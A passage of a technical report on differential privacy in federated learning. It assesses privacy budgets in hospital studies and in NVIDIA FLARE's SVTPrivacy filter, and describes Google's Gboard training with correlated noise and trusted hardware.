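The same patients appear in every row of the comparison, so their privacy losses add up across rows. The losses don't add up across the two periods or the three hospitals, because each has different patients. If each label gives the full privacy loss for its row, the total is 155.

| Noisy results in the comparison of the two periods | ε each | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for disease progression, gender, age, BMI and treatment | 5 | 25 |
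| Summaries of treatment duration and of creatinine, a blood measurement | 5 | 10 |
| t-tests for duration and creatinine | 60 | 120 |
| **All nine** | | **155** |

The p-values for the counts added nothing to the total ε, because the team calculated them from the noisy counts. But the real total is probably higher. A second table gives noisy results for all patients together, and its counts don't match the sums of the noisy counts for the two periods, so the hospitals must have drawn new noise. Its seven rows at ε = 5 would bring the total to 190. If the mean, median and other figures in one row each used ε = 5, the total would be higher still.

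None of these totals gives useful protection. At ε = 60, an output may be about 10²⁶ times as likely with a patient's data as without it.

The team also added no noise to the main results, because it considered regression with a moderate privacy budget too complex to implement. These results came from a linear regression and a Cox model, which is a regression for the time until an event, and showed no significant difference between the periods in treatment duration or disease progression. The article also includes the exact statistics beside the noisy ones. Differential privacy was therefore a side test. That is legitimate, because the study already complied with French research rules without it, but it doesn't support the article's conclusion that the platform ensured "strong privacy guarantees using differential privacy".

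The DARAH team suggested three improvements: more patients per hospital (about a thousand for the most demanding calculations), noise added centrally under secure aggregation, and a mechanism whose privacy losses add up more slowly. Central noise would not help much with so few hospitals. Adding noise once instead of three times cuts its standard deviation by a factor of √3, so accuracy that required ε = 60 would still require about ε = 35.

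### The Swedish registry study

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) compared the main defences directly in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease*. The project is separate from the Swedish heart-failure pilot described earlier. Its data came from national health registries and covered 660,427 people with no recorded heart attack or heart failure by the end of 2020. About 42,000 of them had a heart attack or heart failure in the following four years, and the models were trained to predict who would from ten items such as age, gender, diabetes and medication.

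The researchers, from the Finnish research institute VTT and two IT companies, first held the whole dataset on one platform, where they trained ordinary models and simulated the federation. They then divided the records by county and sent them to the clients.

| County | People | Who ran the client |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 418,000 | The IT company Mediconsult, on Microsoft's cloud |
| Östergötland | 99,148 | The central platform |
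| Uppsala | 74,803 | The IT company Solita, on Google's cloud |
| Södermanland | 68,476 | The central platform |

No hospital ran a client, and the server shared a machine with two of the four clients. The study tested software, networks and separately managed computers, but it was not a real-world deployment in the sense used here, because the clients did not start out holding their own data.

Sharma and colleagues trained two small models, a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a neural network with 66. They trained each for 250 rounds, with 20 passes through the local data per round. They compared plain federated averaging with two protected versions. In one, each client passed its update through SVTPrivacy, a noise filter from NVIDIA's federated-learning software, FLARE. In the other, clients used homomorphic encryption.

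| Method | AUC, neural network | AUC, logistic regression | True cases found, neural network | True cases found, logistic regression | Training time, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 0.670 | 16.6% | 20.5% | 7 seconds |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.680 | 0.663 | 18.4% | 20.4% | 10.5 hours |
| With the noise filter | 0.657 | 0.623 | 7.9% | 1.8% | 17.4 hours |
| With homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 0.664 | 19.0% | 20.5% | 17.7 hours |

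Encryption left accuracy essentially unchanged, while the noise filter lowered it. With the filter, the logistic regression identified only 1.8% of the people who later had a heart attack or heart failure, even though the drop in AUC looks small.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that encryption was the more practical choice, despite its longer running time. But encrypting and decrypting a neural-network update took about 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds, so the cryptography can't have caused the extra seven hours. The noise filter was almost as slow, although it only has to process 66 numbers. The delays more likely came from the network or the small cloud machines. For the logistic regression, all three federated versions took between 18 and 20 minutes.

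The encryption also protected less in this set-up than it would between independent hospitals. The clients held the key that decrypts the combined update, and the central platform ran two of the clients alongside the server. Whoever controlled that platform could have obtained the key, and had already held all the records. Like any encryption of updates, it did not protect the finished model from the people who received it.

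### What SVTPrivacy does to an update

SVTPrivacy is based on the sparse vector technique, a method for checking many values against a threshold and releasing only those that pass. Each client applies it before sending its update. The main settings are a cap γ on the size of each parameter's change, a fraction of parameters to send, and two numbers called epsilon and noise_var. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy* (2021), an older version of the filter, the client does the following:

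1. It puts all the parameter changes in one list and divides them by the number of local training steps.
2. It sets a threshold by adding Laplace noise of scale 2γ/epsilon to a small constant, τ.
3. It takes the size of each change, capped at γ, adds fresh Laplace noise, and accepts the parameter if the result reaches the threshold. It repeats this for the rejected parameters until it has accepted enough.
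4. It draws the required number of parameters at random from the accepted ones. By default it draws with replacement, so it can pick one parameter twice and miss another.
5. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2γ/noise_var to the change in each drawn parameter, caps the result at γ in either direction, and multiplies it by the number of steps again.
6. It sets every other parameter's change to zero and sends the list.

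Unlike the clipping described for the Gaussian mechanism, the cap applies to each parameter separately and not to the length of the whole update.

The filter divides by noise_var, so a larger value means less noise, despite the name. Sharma and colleagues set it to 2 for the neural network, with γ = 0.01, so the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation 1.4 times the largest change the cap allows. For the logistic regression they set it to 1,000, which makes the noise negligible, at about 0.3% of the cap.

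The logistic regression still did worse, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to its greater sensitivity to noise. The random draw in step 4 is a more likely cause. They set the fraction to 0.99, which rounds up to all 11 parameters, and left drawing with replacement switched on. Eleven random draws from 11 parameters pick only about seven different ones on average, so each client would have discarded about four of its 11 changes in every round. With the neural network, each client would have discarded about 27 of 66. Discarding changes at random harms the model but hides little, because the filter still sends the other changes almost exactly.

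#### Does ε cover a round or the whole run?

Sharma and colleagues report an ε of 1 for the neural network, but this covers only how the filter selects parameters in a single round. NVIDIA's current reference page, *nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy module*, gives the privacy loss from releasing the selected values as noise_var multiplied by the number of parameters sent. According to NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE*, a client's total privacy loss is the sum over every use of the filter.

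The neural network sent 60 parameters with noise_var = 2, so each release used an epsilon of 120. Selection added 1, for a total of 121 per round and 30,250 over 250 rounds. The logistic regression used an epsilon of 10,000 for selection and 11 × 1,000 for release, for a total of 21,000 per round and 5.25 million over the whole run.

These sums are deliberately pessimistic, as NVIDIA acknowledges, but more careful accounting would still leave the neural network's total in the thousands. They are also worst-case figures for hiding an entire client, because the cap limits how much all of a county's data can change a parameter. One person among 68,476 or more has far less influence, so the practical protection for individuals is probably much better, though the study gives no ε for them.

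The older code has a more basic flaw. In step 5, the filter adds noise to the original change and caps only the result. If the original change is 100 times the cap, the result almost certainly equals the cap despite the noise, so an observer can be nearly sure of the change's direction. The ratio that ε is supposed to limit grows with the size of the original change, so no finite ε holds. The flaw matters only when changes exceed the cap, which is the case a cap is meant to handle.

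An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE* credited the SVTPrivacy filter with "formal epsilon-differential privacy guarantees" and did not mention how privacy loss adds up over training rounds. The current version describes a practical accountant whose guarantee covers only the filter, not the whole training procedure, and recommends DP-SGD for stronger protection of individual records. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* mentions fixes to SVTPrivacy without describing them. Sharma and colleagues cite the documentation for version 2.4.1. NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy module* lists that version's default settings but does not explain what epsilon covers.

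By default, epsilon and noise_var are both 0.1, and the filter sends 10% of the parameters. For a model with a million parameters, releasing that 10% alone uses an epsilon of 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 per round. An engineer who reads only the epsilon setting would underestimate the privacy loss by a factor of 100,000.

### Federations of drug companies

Pharmaceutical companies use federated learning to protect trade secrets, mainly the structures and test results of their compounds. In MELLODDY, ten companies trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. All ten saw modest gains. The shared model closed 4% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on one measure of accuracy and 2% on another.

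MELLODDY's partners treated even the similarity between two companies' compounds as confidential. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, a paper from the project, says that partners exchanged only "secure updates of model parameters". That phrase could mean secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or just an encrypted connection, so we can't tell from it which of the categories used here fits MELLODDY.

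Descriptions of newer projects are similarly general. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, a 2026 article, covers two. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use some of Lilly's models in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. FAITE is a five-company pilot for biological drugs such as antibodies. According to the article, participants share how their data changed the algorithm but not the data themselves. This is data localisation, and the article mentions no further defence.

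### What the software switches on

A hospital federation usually gets its defences from its software, so the defaults matter. Four of the five packages compared here don't apply differential privacy unless someone adds it.

| Software | Differential privacy | Other defences | Is noise on by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Laplace noise on updates (SVTPrivacy), or Gaussian noise during local training | Homomorphic encryption, secure aggregation, trusted hardware | No |
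| Flower | Central noise, using the Gaussian mechanism, or local noise | Secure aggregation | No |
| OpenFL | A possible response if an audit finds a leak | Privacy audit; FeTS combined it with trusted hardware | No |
| DataSHIELD | None until DARAH wrote dsPrivacy | Blocks results that could identify someone | No, but the blocking is on |
| MediNet | Gaussian noise during local training, with a budget for each dataset | Each hospital checks every request | Unclear |

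Whoever sets up a training job in FLARE has to add the privacy filter to the job's configuration. For Gaussian noise, NVIDIA's documentation points to Opacus, a library that runs DP-SGD in the PyTorch machine-learning framework. According to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, that release adds trusted hardware for aggregation on the server, though NVIDIA presents the release mainly as a way to protect the owner's model and code.

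Flower (2024) introduced built-in differential privacy and a preview of secure aggregation in version 1.8. Users add central noise through a wrapper around their chosen averaging method. Flower's *DifferentialPrivacyServerSideFixedClipping* recommends a noise multiplier of 1.0 or more for strong privacy. This advice is reasonable for phones that rarely take part, but not for hospitals that join every round. With z = 1 and 100 rounds, the formula for ρ given earlier leads to an ε of about 98.

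Flower can now calculate such privacy totals, but its accountant is also optional and off by default. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* (2026) requires the user to state how the server samples clients. One option covers sampling that gives no extra privacy, which is the right choice for most hospital federations. The unit of privacy is the whole client, and in a federation of ten hospitals, the noise needed at that level overwhelms the signal.

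According to *OpenFL*, FeTS uses the OpenFL library, which can test models for leaks. OpenFL's *Privacy Meter* runs a membership inference attack on a model. If the attack succeeds, the hospital can withhold its update, stop the model's release, or retrain with differential privacy and repeat the test. The test checks the actual model and doesn't reduce accuracy if it finds no leak. But if the attack fails, a different one might still succeed.

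#### MediNet's privacy budgets

*MediNet* (Mateo-Navarro, Sarrat-González and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest approach to privacy by default. MediNet, built on Flower and Opacus at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, lets clinicians design and train models through a web page. Each hospital sets a lifetime ε budget for each dataset and a maximum ε for each training job. Before a job runs, the hospital's own machine estimates its ε and blocks it if it would exceed the limit. After the job, the machine subtracts the ε used from the budget, which the central server can't see or change. No other package in the comparison has this kind of limit built in.

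Mateo-Navarro and colleagues do not make clear whether the noise is always on. They call the integration of differential privacy "always-active" in their conclusions, but write elsewhere that the server sends noise settings "when enabled" and that the hospital applies the noise "where configured". The budget can limit only jobs that use noise.

The rules also have gaps. A hospital can set aside part of a dataset for experiments that don't count against the privacy budget. In the demonstration, the final training run used the full dataset, including the patients in the experimental part, so the budget left out those patients' privacy loss from the experiments. An administrator can also reset a budget, for example when a new project has ethics approval. The software logs the reset, but resetting the budget doesn't undo the privacy loss from earlier models.

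MediNet has no hospital results yet. Mateo-Navarro and colleagues tested it with one client and 8,762 synthetic patient records, training a model to predict heart-attack risk. They report ε = 3.82 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the final run. This ε is consistent with 20 passes through the data in total. If each of the ten rounds made 20 passes, as in the platform's own formula, ε would be about 12. The model was 65% accurate but identified almost none of the people at risk, with an F1 score of 0.011 (a measure of how well it identifies them, where 1 is perfect).

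### Does hospital practice favour Laplace noise, encryption or nothing?

| Federation | Sites | People | What the sites shared | Defence beyond transport encryption | ε | Did it protect the final results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | 20 | 16,148 cases | Updates, then local models | None in the main training | None | No |
| FeTS | 49 training, plus public data | 6,314, including test patients | Updates | Trusted hardware | None | No |
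| DARAH | 3 | 149 | Statistics and regression results | Laplace noise on some statistics | 155 or more | No |
| Swedish registry study | 4 | 660,427 | Updates | Laplace noise or homomorphic encryption, in separate runs | 121 per round for the neural network | Only the noisy run, and very weakly |

Two of the four federations used Laplace noise and none used Gaussian noise, but this isn't good evidence that hospitals prefer Laplace, because neither team compared the two. The Swedish researchers used a filter that came with their software, and the DARAH team chose a simple mechanism whose privacy budgets are easy to add up. Laplace noise was a sensible choice for DARAH, which released a few separate numbers, though the team suggested moving to a definition of differential privacy with a δ.

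Encryption beyond the connection itself was no more common. Only the Swedish study used homomorphic encryption, in a test where the central platform already had the data. *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning* (Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 studies, of which two reported differential privacy and three reported a cryptographic defence. Most of those studies used public data, so the review gives little evidence about deployments.

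Three of the four federations, EXAM, FeTS and DARAH (in its regressions), added no noise to their main results. EXAM and FeTS, the two international federations, relied on secure connections and trust between the sites. They were the only ones of the four to train a model across many institutions that held their own patients' data.

Four cases are too few to establish how rare the Gaussian mechanism is. Even if they were a random sample, finding no uses in four would be consistent with a true rate as high as 60%. They also leave out Owkin's breast-cancer federation in France and RACOON, a network of German university radiology departments, either of which could change the count. Because FLARE, Flower and MediNet all offer Gaussian noise, a hospital that follows their documentation today is more likely to use it than the DARAH and Swedish teams were.

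## How do technology companies use differential privacy on users' devices?

Google adds Gaussian noise when it trains the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, whereas the hospital federations EXAM and FeTS trained without noise. Google's server adds the noise, which protects each device's data as a whole, and Google publishes the privacy parameter ρ or ε for individual models. Until recently users had to trust that Google added the noise, but in 2026 it reported a new training system that lets outsiders check.

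### Gboard's guarantees since 2020

Google began federated learning in Gboard as a proof of concept in 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) were the first to train a next-word model for a mass-market product with DP-FedAvg, which clips each client's whole update and adds noise. They reported no ε, because a low ε for DP-FedAvg depends on choosing phones uniformly at random, which Google could not do. Instead, they tested the model for memorised text.

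In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta (2022) announced the first formal guarantee in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*. It covered a next-word model for Spanish speakers in Spain, which Google trained with a new algorithm, DP-FTRL, to reach ρ = 0.81. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the value Google uses for Gboard, the exact conversion gives an ε of about 8.5, and the looser formula from the earlier section gives 9.4. With ε = 8.5, an output can be about 5,000 times as likely with a phone's data as without it. An observer who saw every intermediate model and knew every other phone's updates could detect one phone's participation with an AUC of at most 0.82.

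The unit of privacy is the device, so a person who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two units. The guarantee compares training that includes all of a phone's updates, from every round it joined, with training in which those updates are zero. Each guarantee covers only one model. By 2023 a phone in Spain could have contributed to a next-word model with ρ = 0.35 and to a second model, which re-ranks candidate words, with ρ = 0.89. Its total ρ would be 1.24, or an ε of about 10.9.

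Those two figures come from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which reports more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. By then every neural next-word model in Gboard had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google required one for any new neural language model launched in the keyboard. The six next-word models in the table all had a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round.

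| Model | Phones in the population | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), 2022 | 4.2 million | 2,000 | 7 | 0.81 | 8.5 |
| Spanish (Spain), 2023 | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| US English, 2023 | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 11.2 |
| US English with secure aggregation, 2023 | 13 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
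| Portuguese (Brazil), 2023 | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.7 |

The noise is the same throughout, so the differences in ρ come mostly from how often one phone can take part. Portugal has the weakest guarantee despite the shortest training, because it had so few phones that the server had to return to the same ones sooner.

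Daly and colleagues (2024) counted more than thirty launched models, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69. By May 2025, Google had replaced the last federated language models that lacked differential privacy, according to an updated version of *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024).

### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

Random participation reduces the privacy loss only if every phone has the same chance of joining each round and the observer can't tell which phones joined. A phone running Gboard trains only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. The number of phones that meet these conditions varies with the time of day, and the server has to use whichever are available.

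The resulting selection is far from uniform. Daly and colleagues (2026) report that 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days Google spent training a Japanese model, but only 24% of them contributed. Phones were more likely to be picked if they were available often or when few others were.

Researchers had proposed a scheme in which each phone picks a random moment to check in, but the phone may then need to track how many rounds the server has completed. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues gave up the benefit of sampling and looked for a more efficient way to add noise in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021). Their algorithm is called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader).

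### How DP-FTRL works

The shared model after any round is the starting model plus the sum of all the updates so far, scaled by a learning rate. The noise in that running total is therefore what harms the model. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the total after 1,000 rounds contains 1,000 separate draws of noise. DP-FTRL arranges the noise so that the total contains far fewer draws.

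With eight rounds, it works as follows:

1. In each round, the phones clip their updates to length C and the server adds them up.
2. The server also keeps sums over blocks of rounds: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, then 1–4 and 5–8, then 1–8. It adds one Gaussian draw to each single round's sum and one to each block's sum.
3. To get the running total after round 7, it adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7. This total contains three draws instead of seven.
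4. It computes the new model from the starting model and the noisy total, and sends it to the next phones.

The drawback is that each update now appears in four noisy sums (its own round, a block of two, a block of four and the block of eight), so every draw needs four times the variance for the same privacy. With eight rounds the method can do worse than independent noise, because three draws at four times the variance give a total variance of 12, compared with 7 for independent noise.

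The comparison reverses in longer training. With 1,024 rounds, each update appears in 11 sums, and the total after round 1,023 combines ten of them. The noise variance in that total is 10 × 11 = 110, compared with 1,023 for independent noise, so the standard deviation is about a third as large.

This guarantee holds whatever order the phones arrive in, even if an adversary chooses it. But it depends on how often each phone returns, because two updates from one phone may fall in the same block. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked this for one variant in their 2021 conference paper and later corrected the privacy accounting.

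### Noise that cancels itself

Successive running totals share blocks, so their noise is correlated. In effect, the server subtracts some of the noise that it added earlier. Matrix factorisation uses this idea directly. Let $X$ hold the sum of the clipped updates for each round, one round per row, and let $A$ be the matrix that turns rows into running totals. The designer splits $A$ into two factors, $A = RS$, and the server releases

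$$\tilde{X} = X + S^{-1}Z$$

where $Z$ is independent Gaussian noise. The choice of $S$ determines how much old noise the server subtracts in each round.

In a very simple version, the server adds a fresh draw of noise each round and subtracts half of the previous round's draw. The running total then contains the latest draw in full and half of every earlier one. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of this total is 5.1 times that of one draw, compared with 10 times for independent noise. But an observer can combine successive rounds to remove some of the noise, so for a phone that takes part once, each draw must be 15% larger to give the same privacy. This raises the multiple from 5.1 to 5.9, which is still 41% less than with independent noise.

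In this version, ρ also depends on the spacing of a phone's contributions. It is 50% higher for a phone that joins two adjacent rounds than for one that joins two distant rounds, because the traces of the adjacent updates overlap. With independent noise, ρ would be the same in both cases.

Google therefore uses a timer on each phone that blocks it from contributing again for a set period. The first Spanish model used 24 hours, which kept any phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart. For the 2023 model, Google raised the period to 144 hours, which increased the minimum gap to 526 rounds. With 4.2 million phones and 6,500 per round, the minimum gap could not have exceeded about 647 rounds. The longer gap is the main reason ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

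Designers can also optimise the matrix by computer. In one production model, a version called BandMF reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with other settings unchanged. But engineers have to estimate the number of rounds and the gap between contributions before training, and BandMF is less efficient if the real gap is shorter than estimated. The server also has to store hundreds of old noise vectors, each the size of the model, compared with about 11 for the block method.

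McMahan, Xu and Zhang's alternative, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) mechanism, needs to store only about four vectors. Each is a sum of past noise that fades at its own rate. In every round, the server subtracts a weighted mix of these vectors from the newly drawn noise. Eight numbers describe the scheme, and it tolerates poor estimates of the gap and the number of rounds. For Indonesian, with similar accuracy after 2,350 rounds, ε fell from 9.29 with the block method to 3.93 with BLT. For Spanish, ε was 3.46 with BLT, compared with 4.82 with BandMF.

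Population size still affects the privacy guarantee. Among the models that Google launched with BLT, ε was 1.2 for Brazil, 8.2 for Portugal and 11.6 for Mexico.

### Setting the clipping bound, cohort and number of rounds

Xu and colleagues looked for a clipping bound by letting the algorithm adjust it during small trial runs with 500 phones per round. Each phone reported whether its update was shorter than the current bound, and the server used a noisy count of the answers to move the bound towards the median update length. For British English the estimate settled, and the team fixed the bound, C, at 5. With the same method, one German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The team kept the bound fixed in the final training runs.

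The noise multiplier of 7 and the cohort of 6,500 came from simulations on public Stack Overflow data. The team assumed that multiplying both by the same factor would leave accuracy unchanged, because the noise in the average stays the same. To check this, it compared 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7 on more than three language tasks. The larger cohort gave similar or slightly better final quality. The larger multiplier cuts the privacy loss from a single contribution by a factor of about 170, while each phone contributes only 13 times as often.

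Each model needed between 430 and 3,600 rounds. The team first trained each model on public web text to reduce the number of rounds, and so the number of contributions per phone. For British English, this saved about 1,000 rounds.

### Did the suggestions get worse?

Google compared the new models with the ones already in the keyboard by giving each set to a different group of users. In five European languages, where the previous next-word models counted word sequences, the new neural models raised the share of suggestions that people picked by 3% to 8%.

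The fairer test is against neural models without differential privacy, which the new ones replaced in four markets.

| Market | Change in suggestions picked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| Brazil | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| India (English) | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Mexico | −0.15% | +0.29% |

These differences are tiny, but they don't isolate the effect of the noise, because the new models also benefited from public pretraining and more careful tuning. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, credit both with keeping the US model's quality almost unchanged. Google's results show that a private model can match its predecessor when a large team improves other parts of the training at the same time, but the tests did not measure how much better the same recipe would do without noise.

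### Apple and Meta

Apple and Meta also run federated learning on phones. Google's papers describe how both systems work but give no ε for either, so they allow no comparison with Gboard.

Apple has used its system to train models for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system encrypts updates with keys that last for one round, adds up the updates in memory and applies differential privacy. Apple has not published the phone or server code.

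Apple has described two other approaches for statistics. Its 2017 design uses local noise. Its 2024 design, cited in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), uses distributed noise and relies on servers not colluding. Apple has also used federated analytics with differential privacy to identify iconic scenes in its Photos app.

Meta's system, Papaya, lets phones compute updates at their own pace instead of in synchronised rounds. Each phone masks its update with random numbers, and trusted hardware on Meta's server handles the secrets needed to remove the masks from the total. Eichner and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify what the system does. They describe how Meta hides individual updates but do not say whether it adds noise to the result.

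Apple, Google and Meta have also built trusted hardware services that run large language models on users' requests. These services protect what a user sends to a model, but they do not limit what the model reveals about its training data.

### Users have to believe that the server adds the noise

If a central server were meant to add the noise but left it out, the model would look much the same to users. Zhang and colleagues list Google's safeguards, which are all internal: a separate team runs the training service, the service does not log individual updates, several people must approve access, and reviewers check the code. A technically skilled user could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone, but not the software on the server.

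Secure aggregation only partly removes the need to trust the server. In June 2023 Google launched a US English model that combined it with DP-FTRL, so the server received only totals of the phones' updates. But those totals arrived without the full noise, and the server had to add the noise itself. A dishonest operator could also fill a round with fake phones whose updates it already knew, then subtract those updates from the total to recover the one real update.

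That model's ρ improved from 1.31 to 0.25 because Google raised the timer from 48 to 144 hours and halved the number of rounds. The improvement did not come from secure aggregation, which made training noticeably slower.

Distributed noise, where each phone adds a small share, would reduce the trust needed. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes Google's use of it for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that expands a selection to the text a user probably wants. But Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so Google relied on tests for memorisation. The phones could not be sampled at random, and the correlated noise that replaces sampling requires a record of the earlier draws, which a server can easily keep but phones that join once and leave cannot.

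### Moving the noise into trusted hardware

Eichner and colleagues proposed keeping central noise but running the server's program where Google can't see or change it. They called the design confidential federated computations. In the version that Google now uses to train Gboard models, it works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program and the software that runs it, and records both in a public log that nobody can quietly alter. An access policy names the exact program and the fingerprints of the software allowed to process the data.
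2. Each phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in the log. It then encrypts its training data and uploads them with the policy attached.
3. The key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to hardware that proves it is running the approved software.
4. The program trains the model with clipping and correlated noise, and releases only noisy results.
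5. The key service records each release, so that the operator can't rerun the program on the same data to get a second result.

Without the last step, an operator could run a round many times with fresh noise and average the noise away, or run it with and without one person and subtract one result from the other. This step also complicates recovery from crashes. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it can restart from the state saved in any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. Repeating round 200 would release a second noisy copy of the same model. The policy can also cap the privacy loss. An example policy in Daly and colleagues' 2026 paper stops the program if ρ would exceed 0.58.

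Fake phones are less of a threat in this design, because the noise hides one person's contribution even if every other contribution is fake.

#### What Google has deployed

Google first used the system to gather statistics. One use was to discover new words that people type in Gboard, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025). Cheu and colleagues describe another in Google's Recorder app, where a small language model inside the trusted hardware sorts transcripts by topic and the system releases only noisy counts. The stated ε covered a single upload, so someone who uploaded every week had weaker protection over a year.

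In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described model training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google was using it in production for Gboard. The old system had reached 8.5 million phones over 38 days for the Japanese model. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

It also improved privacy, because the server has all the uploads before training starts and can space them evenly. Training an English model for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads takes 32.5 million contributions. With 11.8 million uploads available, no phone had to contribute more than three times, and its contributions were at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a phone could contribute eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach ρ = 0.232, while the old one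 would have needed 9.54.

Google then compared a model trained this way with the English model already in Gboard, using 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model had ρ = 0.215 (ε of about 4.1), compared with ρ = 0.641 (ε of about 7.5) for the old one. People typed at the same speed and corrected about as many words with both models. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

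#### What outsiders can and cannot check

Anyone can now read the program that adds the noise, and a phone will not upload data under a policy that is missing from the log. This improves on internal controls, but the guarantee still depends on the hardware. Users must trust that AMD or Intel built the chips properly and does not collude with Google. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might learn something from the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs or their patterns of memory access. Eichner and colleagues excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the machines, and Google may operate the machines itself.

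Google can also see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so it can't claim the privacy benefit of random sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding the selection by shuffling the uploads or loading more of them than a round needs. They explain what auditors could check but do not report an outside audit.

Few other systems have come this far. *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems based on trusted hardware or on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a calculation correct without revealing its inputs. It finds that methods for verifying aggregation are comparatively mature, but verifying training still takes a lot of computation and rarely works for modern models. Google's largest model so far on the new system has 10 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

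### What hospitals lack

The first condition is scale. When 6,500 phones per round train a 6.4-million-parameter Gboard model with a noise multiplier of 7, the noise in each round's average is about 2.7C long, where C is the clipping norm. This is longer than the signal, but over thousands of rounds the signal builds up while much of the noise cancels. With ten hospitals and the same model and noise multiplier, the noise would be about 1,770C long.

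Correlated noise works well for phones because each one joins a few widely spaced rounds. It would not help hospitals, because a hospital normally joins every round. In the simple scheme that subtracts half of the previous noise draw, the draws would then have to be twice as large, which would cancel the benefit.

Google also controls the entire system, including the keyboard app, the timer, the server and the choice of which models to launch, so it could make differential privacy mandatory for every team. In a hospital federation, each partner has to agree to the loss of accuracy. Google can also test a new model on millions of people, because a bad word suggestion does them very little harm. Hospitals can't test a weaker diagnostic model on patients as freely.

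The third condition is expertise. Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and Zheng Xu helped invent DP-FTRL and then helped deploy it in Gboard, yet even the inventors had to correct their own privacy accounting. A hospital team is more likely to depend on whatever its software offers and on someone else's calculation of ε.

Hospitals have an advantage over phones because each one holds all its own records and can draw a truly random batch at every training step. If a hospital protects individual records or patients rather than the hospital as a whole, it can gain the privacy benefit of random sampling, which Google could not use.

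## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost on medical data?

How much accuracy is lost depends mainly on how many people or institutions the noise is spread across. Models trained at a single-digit ε lost little accuracy in simulations with hundreds of clients, or with thousands of patients at each site. With about a hundred patients per site, a model trained at a single-digit ε did little better than guessing. In a federation of two clients, noise meant to hide a whole client's contribution seriously reduced accuracy even at an ε of 100 per round.

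### Five simulated federations

Five recent experiments report results with and without differential privacy noise. In each, one team held all the data, though three divided it by the place it came from.

*Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues, 2026) forecasts COVID-19 cases in Germany's 400 counties from ten days of earlier counts. Each county was a client. The server added Gaussian noise to the sum of the counties' clipped updates, so the guarantee covers everything one county contributed.

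In three other experiments, each client ran DP-SGD on its own data to hide individual records. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) predicted HIV infection from questionnaires that men who have sex with men answered in 13 European cities. Each city was a client, with training data from 59 to 127 people. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) split 15,847 images among eight artificial hospitals. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) divided Stanford Hospital's chest X-rays, from 65,240 patients, among four clients.

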